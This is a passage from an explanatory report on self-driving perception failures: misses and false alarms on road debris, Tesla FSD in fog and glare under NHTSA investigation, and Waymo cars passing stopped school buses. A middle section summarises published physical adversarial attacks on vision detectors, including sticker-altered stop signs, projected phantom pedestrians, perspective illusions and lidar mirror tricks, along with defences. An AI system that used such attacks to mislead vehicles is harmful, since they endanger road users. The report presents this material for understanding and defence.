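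Cleaning up false alarms can also make real objects harder to find. On Lost and Found, the steps that use SAM3 raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but they also raised the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 11.0%. Averaging over segments caused part of that increase, and suppressing the road probably caused the rest. If SAM3 labels a small plank as road, the plank gets the lowest score in the image. Reaching 95% detection then requires a threshold so low that a lot of ordinary scenery is flagged as well.

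The method is also far too slow for driving. It takes 7.7 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 65 mph travels more than 220 metres in that time. Running SAM3 takes up most of those 7.7 seconds. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes work on a faster version of another method, PixOOD, for use in vehicles.

### Soft or hard

Vision-language models can connect camera images with what people have written about the objects in them, and people have written extensively about materials and objects such as concrete and plastic bags. In principle, such a model could recognise a carton, a bin liner or a roll of carpet even if no driving dataset contains one, and estimate the effect of hitting it.

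So far, research on road obstacles has mostly used these models to find unusual objects. *SAFe* uses SAM3's text prompts only to identify ordinary scenery. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and needs no retraining. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's larger anomalies, it reached an average precision of about 92.8% and wrongly flagged 2.9% of ordinary pixels when set to detect 95% of anomalous ones. On the small obstacles, its false-positive rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no retraining. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an average precision on the larger anomalies 6.4 points higher than that of Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on.

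None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether a method can tell soft objects from hard ones. They label pixels as ordinary or unusual, so a method gets the same credit for flagging a paper bag as for flagging an anvil. A fair test of damage estimation would use pairs of objects that look alike but would do different amounts of damage to a car, such as a rock and a crumpled grey bag. It would also need to include the car's speed, because a plank that is harmless at 10 mph can wreck a tyre at 70 mph.

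Even a very good model could not distinguish some hazards from harmless objects using a picture alone. An empty carton, for example, looks the same as one full of bricks. A bag or an empty carton may shift in the wind of a passing truck, but the car has to watch long enough to detect the movement. When it can't watch that long, it should act on the small chance of bricks, as with the 2% chance of concrete above.

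Carmakers could collect some of the missing data cheaply. Whenever a car drives over something, it can record the jolt from its motion sensors along with the camera images from just before. Thousands of these records would teach a network which objects are soft without anyone labeling them. However, drivers steer around objects that look dangerous, so nearly all the records would come from objects that seemed harmless, and the network would learn least about the ones that can wreck a car.

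## Altered signs and projected images

Someone could deliberately change a scene to make a detector fail, as researchers have done with stickers, projectors and mirrors. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, even though a person would ignore the change.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of how this can happen. Imagine a detector that multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adds up the results. Someone then makes each of the *n* pixels slightly brighter or darker, by an amount ε, choosing whichever direction lowers the score:

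score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

drop in score = ε × *m* × *n*

Here *m* is the average size of the weights. If the picture has a million pixels, *m* is 0.001, and each pixel changes by one brightness step out of 255, the score falls by 3.9. Under the formula for the toy truck detector, that fall from a starting score of 2 would cut confidence in a stop sign from 88% to 13%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.004. A detector can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a pattern that someone has computed to fool it.

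Real networks are not simple sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a simple sum near a given picture, and found that this is less true when the picture is changed in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum shows why tiny changes can matter when there are many pixels, but it probably isn't the full explanation.

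### Flaws or useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors result naturally from training, because some of the patterns that help predict a label are faint and mean nothing to people. Altering those patterns can change the predicted label while the picture looks the same to a person.

Researchers trained a new network only on deliberately mislabelled pictures. To make one, they might slightly alter a picture of a dog until a previously trained network labelled it a cat, then file it under "cat". They tested the new network on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. It was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, each class always got the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently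 pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The faint patterns added by the alterations must therefore contain real information about the object.

Some evidence counts against the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who acknowledge part of it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples seem to be plain flaws. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly labelled version, but this is unlikely to explain the 43.7%, which came from a version whose visible information was misleading. People may also be able to detect some of these patterns. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who saw certain kinds of adversarial pictures agreed with the network's labels well above chance. *Adversarial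 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenged the claim by Ilyas's team.

If adversarial examples are flaws, a carmaker might be able to remove them with better training and still detect as many real objects. But if they rely on patterns that are useful for detection, a detector that ignores those patterns will probably miss more real objects.

### Stickers on stop signs

A camera cannot reliably pick up a change of one brightness step from a printed sign, so physical attacks use visible changes. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network distinguished 17 kinds of US road sign and was right on 91% of ordinary test pictures. The network labelled the stickered sign a 45 mph speed limit in photographs from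 all 15 positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Another sticker design, which looked like graffiti, worked from only two thirds of the positions.

The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had built the network and had full access to it. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car's detector has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection soon afterwards, but Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an improved version of their method could fool a detector too. The network's confidence in "speed limit 45" was below 80% in all 15 photographs. A strict confidence threshold would therefore have rejected the wrong label, but the car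 still wouldn't have recognised a stop sign.

### The same attacks on cars people buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three methods of hiding a sign from a detector, including RP2, by Eykholt's team. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public networks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign. They tested each combination three times.

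| Method | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Laboratory results were a poor guide to which attack would work, since the method with the best record failed on every car. But the two successful combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked in all three runs, so attackers could reliably fool that car without knowing anything about its software.

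Part of the reason for the failures may be that three of the four cars remember signs. When Wang and colleagues showed one of these cars a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, the car still displayed the sign at the right place on the road. If a car has *k* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability *q*, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *q*^*k*

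chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Over ten frames, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while one that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time succeeds 65% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but the memory that protects against misses also makes false positives more likely.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The tests were also limited to hiding attacks on cars driving at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Three runs is a small number, since a sticker that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight.

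### Projected people and reflected cars

A projector can cause the opposite error, a false positive. In 2020 experiments described in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. They also added a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. A Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, gave false notifications for projected signs.

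A projection, like a shadow, returns no radar echo. The car therefore should not have braked under the rule Tesla described after the Florida crashes, which required the camera and radar to agree before emergency braking. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to the camera even when no other sensor detected anything. That policy is reasonable for pedestrians, but it allows anything that looks enough like a person to the camera to slow the car.

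More recent work suggests that other systems have the same problem. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes images drawn in distorted perspective to look like solid vehicles from an approaching camera. Several detectors classified them as real vehicles, apparently because of details such as wheels and rear edges. This may be a weaker example of a failure that people would avoid, since a good perspective illusion can also briefly fool a driver. The illusion also depends on the camera's position, so it should break down as the car moves.

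Lidar would not register a flat picture as a solid vehicle, but mirrors can cause false readings. Lidar calculates positions as though each laser pulse travels in a straight line, so if a mirror diverts the pulse to another object, the lidar places that object in the direction of the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested this on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a safety driver on board. The software consistently treated the reflection as an obstacle, and the vehicle stopped so abruptly that a following car would probably have hit it.

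### Emergency lights at night

Flashing emergency lights can disrupt a detector even when no one intends an attack. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, put such lights on a parked car and filmed it with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 90% with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, falling below 40% in three of the four detectors. In one pair of frames, confidence was 98% with the lights off and 3% with them on.

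The cause was lens flare, which changed the colours of the car in the picture. In one test the lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. The effect was strong in the dark and slight in good light. Blue lights hardly affected one detector, Faster R-CNN, but with red and blue lights its confidence was below 40% in a fifth of the frames.

Feldman and colleagues tried three standard trackers, and none of them compensated for the missed detections, even though each dip is short. At 1.3 flashes a second, a full cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 22 metres. A tracker that kept the parked vehicle in its estimate through each dip would lose little time.

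These results could explain some of the 16 Tesla crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, but the researchers did not have Tesla's detectors and do not claim to have reproduced its software. The effect is very unlikely to explain the Culver City crash, which happened in daylight. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" around flashing emergency lights, but did not name any. Tesla replied that its programme of rewards for reporting security faults did not cover adversarial changes to the environment, but a fire engine's lights are a normal part of the road.

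### How serious the threat is

Deliberate attacks seem to be a small danger at present. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that the attacks researchers had proposed by then had "not yet been encountered in the wild". That statement is old, and the lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that the danger is small. A sign that appears on a billboard for an eighth of a second leaves nothing for an investigator to find, and the driver would probably report the car's reaction as ordinary phantom braking.

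There are better reasons to doubt that such attacks will become common. An attack has to work on the particular car's software, and from the distances and angles at which the car makes its decision. If the car's map lists a stop sign, the map still shows it when stickers confuse the camera. Vandals also have simpler options, such as stealing the sign, which would endanger human drivers too.

Millions of cars can run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them until the maker changes the software. A single trick is less likely to fool all human drivers, because they differ from one another.

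### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise left it at 86% or more. When the improved network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would not have caught most of these errors.

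On those digits, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures as well. That may not hold for harder tasks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that when Ilyas's team removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. In a car, lower accuracy could mean missing more real pedestrians in order to resist an attack that almost nobody attempts. (Some researchers instead try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter a label.)

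Another approach is to check each detection afterwards. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to judge whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth looked real. Together they caught 99.4% of phantoms in a test without rejecting any real objects. But a check that wrongly rejects one real object in 1,000 could still make no errors in a test of, for example, 3,000 real objects. If a car met a million real pedestrians for every projected one, such a check would reject about 1,000 real pedestrians for each projection it removed.

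Requiring a second sensor to confirm each detection has the same drawback, as the crossing trailers showed. The drawback is smaller for signs. A car could compare an unexpected stop sign with its map and give less weight to one in the middle of an advertisement. It would still need to obey a road worker's temporary handheld sign, which no map would list.

For emergency lights, Feldman and colleagues designed a defence called Caracetamol. It adds a second detector, trained on pictures with artificial emergency lights, and combines both detectors' results. With two of the detectors they tested, it raised average confidence in real cars by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, and it was fast enough for driving. Because it keeps everything the original detector found, it should not cause new misses. But it may also keep both detectors' false alarms, and the researchers measured only confidence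 and speed, not how often the system reported a car that wasn't there.

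## Driving into glare and fog without knowing it

Emergency lights can hide one car from a detector for a fraction of a second at a time, but fog, dust or a low sun can hide everything ahead for much longer. In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into crashes in such conditions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires driver supervision and now relies on cameras alone.

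### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility began with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is required before it can seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars under investigation at 3,203,754, up from 2.4 million, and lists six more incidents for review.

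The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its view has deteriorated and to warn the driver, not that it performs poorly in fog. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers led the agency to more crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

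The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to no crash at all. Tesla claimed no benefit for the other six.

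Nine may well be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. It is also hard to judge the risk from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars without knowing how many miles people drove with FSD in fog or glare. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month and driving mode, but not by weather.

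### An empty road and an unseen road

In thick fog, a detector may report no objects even with a stopped truck 60 metres ahead, just as it would on an empty road in clear weather. If the truck is visible as a faint grey shape, the detector might label it "truck, 0.3", and later software can respond to that low confidence. If the fog hides the truck completely, the detector gives later software no label or score to respond to.

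How much an empty report is worth depends on how well the camera is working. Suppose that on a busy motorway there is a vehicle within 100 metres half the time, and that the detector finds 99% of vehicles in clear air and never reports one that isn't there. If it reports nothing, the chance that there is a vehicle ahead anyway is

(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1%

If glare cuts the detection rate to 40%, the miss rate rises from 1% to 60%, and the chance that a hazard is present when the detector reports nothing rises to 37.5%. With the camera completely blinded, that chance is 50%, the same as if the car had no detector. Software that treats an empty report the same way in clear conditions, in glare and with a blinded camera will keep the car's speed in all three cases. A network that goes straight from images to steering and braking can have the same problem, because it may have learned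 to respond to a featureless view as it would to a clear one.

One solution is to require evidence that the road is clear, instead of assuming it is when no obstacle is detected. An occupancy map could label each cell "filled", "empty" or "unknown". Lidar suits this approach, because a pulse that returns from the road surface 60 metres away must have crossed empty space to get there. A camera can do something similar by looking for lane lines and road texture. But fresh tarmac has little texture, so a car that slows whenever it can't confirm the road is clear would slow there too.

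The system can also check for tracks that end unexpectedly. A vehicle 40 metres ahead can change lanes or pull away, but it can't vanish, so if its track ends without any such movement, the camera has probably stopped picking it up. This check would not help with a vehicle the system never detected.

### When a score of 90% stops meaning 90%

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Out of 1,000 detections with a score of 90%, about 900 should be real objects. Networks are often overconfident, and engineers can correct for this after training. Suppose a network's raw output for a detection is 4, which the usual formula turns into a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−4), or 98%. If only 88% of such detections are real, dividing the raw output by 2 corrects the score to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2), or 88%.

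The engineers chose the number 2 using a set of test pictures, so the correction works for pictures like those. In fog, the same raw output may go with a very different chance of being right, and the formula has no way to account for that. The overall figures can hide the error. In this invented example, the software has judged 10,000 scenes to have a 1% chance of a vehicle in the lane:

| Conditions | Scenes | Scenes with a vehicle in the lane | Actual share |
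|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,800 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Fog or glare | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The software is perfectly calibrated over the whole test set, but it understates the danger in fog and glare by a factor of 30. If the test set had contained no fog, even breaking down the results by weather would not have revealed this.

Training can make the problem worse. In most road pictures, a smooth, pale area is sky, so a detector may learn to be very confident that such areas contain no vehicles. An anomaly score, which researchers also use to find debris, could flag a foggy picture as unfamiliar. But if the training data include plenty of fog, the picture will look familiar even though the fog still hides the road.

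### Warning the driver in time

Tesla therefore needs software that detects when the cameras' view is degraded. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA names two such programs, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the thresholds, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses each program produced. A fog detector, like a truck detector, has to trade misses against false alarms.

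In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, and NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. The agency wants to know why Tesla changed the alert and what testing it did of the effect on safety. The change might be sensible if the alert often appeared when FSD was working well, because drivers who get too many needless warnings start ignoring them.

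NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long until it alerts the driver and switches off. These delays matter a great deal. If a car at speed *v* brakes with deceleration *a* after a delay *t*, the distance it needs to stop is

*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Suppose drivers can see 100 metres in fog, and the car brakes at 0.8 g on a dry road. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within that distance from about 66 mph. If the driver is looking elsewhere and relies on an alert, the system might take one second to issue it after the hazard comes into view, and the driver might take another 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. The highest safe speed then falls to about 46 mph. At motorway speeds, the alert has to come when the car enters the fog, before any hazard is in view.

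NHTSA also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can list only the ones it has discovered. The agency asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made misses more common. A higher confidence threshold could have had that effect, but NHTSA has not claimed that this happened.

### What each sensor loses

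Fog scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is *V*, the share left at distance *d* is about e^(−3*d*/*V*). A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, so its share is the square of that. With a visibility of 150 metres:

| Distance to object | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar light left |
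|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 61% | 37% |
| 50 m | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% |
| 150 m | 5% | 0.2% |

Lidar also receives stray echoes from the fog. The table shows that adding lidar is not a complete solution to fog, though it doesn't mean that lidar is seven times worse than a camera at 100 metres, because lidar receivers are very sensitive. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that such conditions have little effect on radar or lidar, which is right about radar but understates the effect of fog on lidar.

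Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with very little loss. Dust affects cameras, lidar and radar much as fog does. Glare is mainly a problem for cameras, because a pixel at its maximum brightness gives the same reading whether a truck or open sky is in front of it. Radar does not register sunlight, and lidar detects reflections of its own pulses, though strong sunlight adds some noise.

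### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk has argued that radar made Tesla's system worse. In a post that Jalopnik quotes, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks make sense as the general solution.

The first argument has some merit. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a vehicle with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar measures it with an error of 10 metres. (Radar usually measures distance well, but it can match an echo to the wrong object.) A simple average of the two has an error of 5.1 metres, much worse than the camera alone. Weighting each sensor by its reliability gives the camera 96% of the weight and reduces the error to 1.96 metres, barely better than leaving the radar out. An engineer could reasonably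 decide that the radar isn't worth including, particularly if it also makes the car brake for bridges.

If fog increases the camera's error to 50 metres, weighting the two sensors correctly gives a combined error of 9.8 metres. But if the software keeps its clear-weather weights, the error is 48 metres, and the radar has hardly helped. The software therefore still has to detect that the camera is impaired. Radar makes this easier, because a large disagreement between the sensors is a sign that something is wrong.

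Musk conceded in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He objected that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras combined with the radar available then. Electrek's editor, who received the messages, replied that such radars did exist, and got no answer on that point. Electrek also writes that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras. High-resolution radar is now widely available, so his objection is much weaker than it was in 2021.

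Human drivers show that good driving without radar is possible. However, people usually notice when they can't see the road, and can slow down, lower the visor or pull over. Many still drive too fast in fog, but they rarely mistake it for an empty road. FSD allegedly fails to detect when its cameras can't see well enough, so the fact that people can drive by eye doesn't establish that FSD can drive safely without radar.

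Radar could probably have helped in any of the nine crashes where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead, since radar cruise control has long been good at following those. It is less likely to have helped with a stopped vehicle, whose echo the software might have dismissed, or with the pedestrian, because people reflect radar weakly. NHTSA did not report in its summaries whether the vehicles ahead were moving. The Teslas that crashed at Williston and Delray Beach had radar.

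Tesla also argues more broadly that FSD is safer than manual driving. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The FSD figures are averages over all conditions, with a person supervising. If 1% of the miles were in fog or glare and the collision rate there were ten times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate would be only 9% higher than the rate elsewhere. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving on average and still be dangerous in fog.

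### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network receives the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could well help. If a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and processing squeezes them evenly into 256, each level in the picture covers 16 raw ones. A car that differs from the bright haze around it by ten raw levels might disappear from the picture but remain in the raw data. However, raw data cannot recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum value, or restore the contrast that fog has removed.

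NHTSA wants a technical description of photon counting, its test results in poor visibility, and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. The agency also asks whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its technical submissions confidential. One of them, according to Tesla, contains low-visibility data captured using direct photon counting. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim about glare.

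Tesla's marketing has been less cautious. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a Musk post that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post whose video said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

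In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency wants the related emails, test records and safety assessments, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. The contents are not public, and the title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew. It suggests praise for radar, but it could be ironic or refer to something narrower than the safety of the whole system.

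Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026 and do not appear to be public. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would be by September 2027. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026. In the announcement, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and more natural speeds in bad weather, but gives no figures for fog or glare. The release notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed driving profiles, where a driver has the least time to respond to a late warning.

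## School buses and the difference between a written rule and a learned one

A stopped school bus is much easier to see than a truck in fog. It is large and yellow, with flashing red lights and a folding stop sign called a stop arm. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when these signals are on, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

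### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove the length of its left side. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus, while students were getting off nearby, and it also passed the stop arm.

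NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Atlanta's school district counted six from May onward, the last on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district counted 20 between the start of the school year and 1 December. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Nobody was hurt in either city.

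On 20 November, the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during the hours when children get on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

### How a change in prediction affected the bus rule

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features caused no trouble with school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

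Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, after the whole fleet had the update.

The explanation is plausible but probably doesn't cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, fewer than the 20 that Austin alone had issued by then, so at least eight either had another cause or had not been traced to this one. If the first of Atlanta's six cases happened in May, as the district's count suggests, an August release can't have caused it.

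Waymo has not published which of these parts were learned. The changed prediction method could be a retrained network or new code around the old one, and the features for priority vehicles could be learned or written by hand. Any particular violation may come from perception, planning or hand-written logic. For example, code that runs two checks in the wrong order could rank courtesy to a bus above the legal requirement.

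### Violations after the update

Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district replied that five more incidents had occurred in November. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout took 12 days. But further incidents occurred in January, when every car had it.

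NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on an undivided road in Austin, in clear daylight. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

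Those five drivers lend some support to Waymo's comparison with people. But if human drivers often break the law, a car can be better than they are and still break it regularly. In December, NHTSA had asked Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without that number, outsiders can't calculate what share of those buses the cars passed illegally.

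The NTSB also began looking into a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation of whether a remedy worked) covering 2,895 cars, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

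That is fairly strong evidence of improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. Austin's 20 citations came in about 15 weeks of school, or 1.3 a week. April to early November 2026 had roughly 20 weeks of school, so at the earlier rate Waymo would have received about 27 citations in Austin alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop to zero. However, a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it and issues a ticket, and Waymo did not claim that there had been no violations. Better remote assistance or different routes could also have contributed to the improvement, along with the driving software.

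### What the law covers that examples may not

The Texas law that applied in Austin, section 545.066 of the state's Transportation Code, requires a driver to stop before reaching a school bus that is operating its visual signal. The driver may go again when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal is no longer on.

These terms cover cases that nobody listed. If its signal is on, a bus with a new type of lamp, or one painted for a parade, still meets the conditions. Anyone can read the conditions and see that a driver's impatience is not among them. If the legislature wants to add an exception, it can change one sentence, and the change applies to every driver in the state.

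Written rules can be unclear in some cases too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates. People settle these cases by asking what the rule is for, and a court can make the answer binding. Drivers also have to know which state's rule applies, since many states don't require oncoming traffic on a divided road to stop for a school bus.

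A network trained on examples of driving receives no such terms. It might learn from recordings of people waiting for school buses, in which the lights usually go off just before everyone leaves. Several simpler rules fit those recordings equally well. The table compares two of them with the Texas law:

| Situation | Texas law | "Go when no red light is visible" | "Go when other cars go" |
|---|---|---|---|
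| Lights go off and everyone leaves | Go | Go | Go |
| Lights are flashing, but a van hides them | Wait | Go | Wait |
| Lights are flashing, but other drivers pass | Wait | Wait | Go |
| Bus driver waves the car past | Go | Wait | Wait |

If nearly all the training examples are like the first row, training does little to favor the law over either shortcut. The learned rule consists of weights, so engineers can't read it and notice that it gets the second row wrong. They can test the network in all four situations, but only if they have thought of them.

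Retraining can also change a learned rule that nobody meant to change. Suppose that a network estimates the chance that a stopped bus wants to pull out, using this formula:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − *w*))

The formula applies when the bus has flashing lights, and *w* is the weight the network gives them. With *w* = 0.5, the chance is 38%. Engineers then retrain the network because it is too slow to recognise that a city bus with a flashing indicator is about to move. This raises *w* to 2 and the chance to 73%. If the car makes way for any bus that scores above 50%, it will now also try to make way for a school bus that is loading children. Nobody has edited the school-bus rule, and a test on city buses would show only that the network had improved.

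This example is invented, though it matches the outline of Waymo's account. Hand-written programs can break in similar ways, since changing one function often affects another. But a programmer can search the code for everything that uses the changed function, whereas a weight in a network may affect thousands of unnamed situations. Two versions of a network can also have the same overall score but behave differently in a rare situation, as in D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification.

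### Hidden lights and the decision to go

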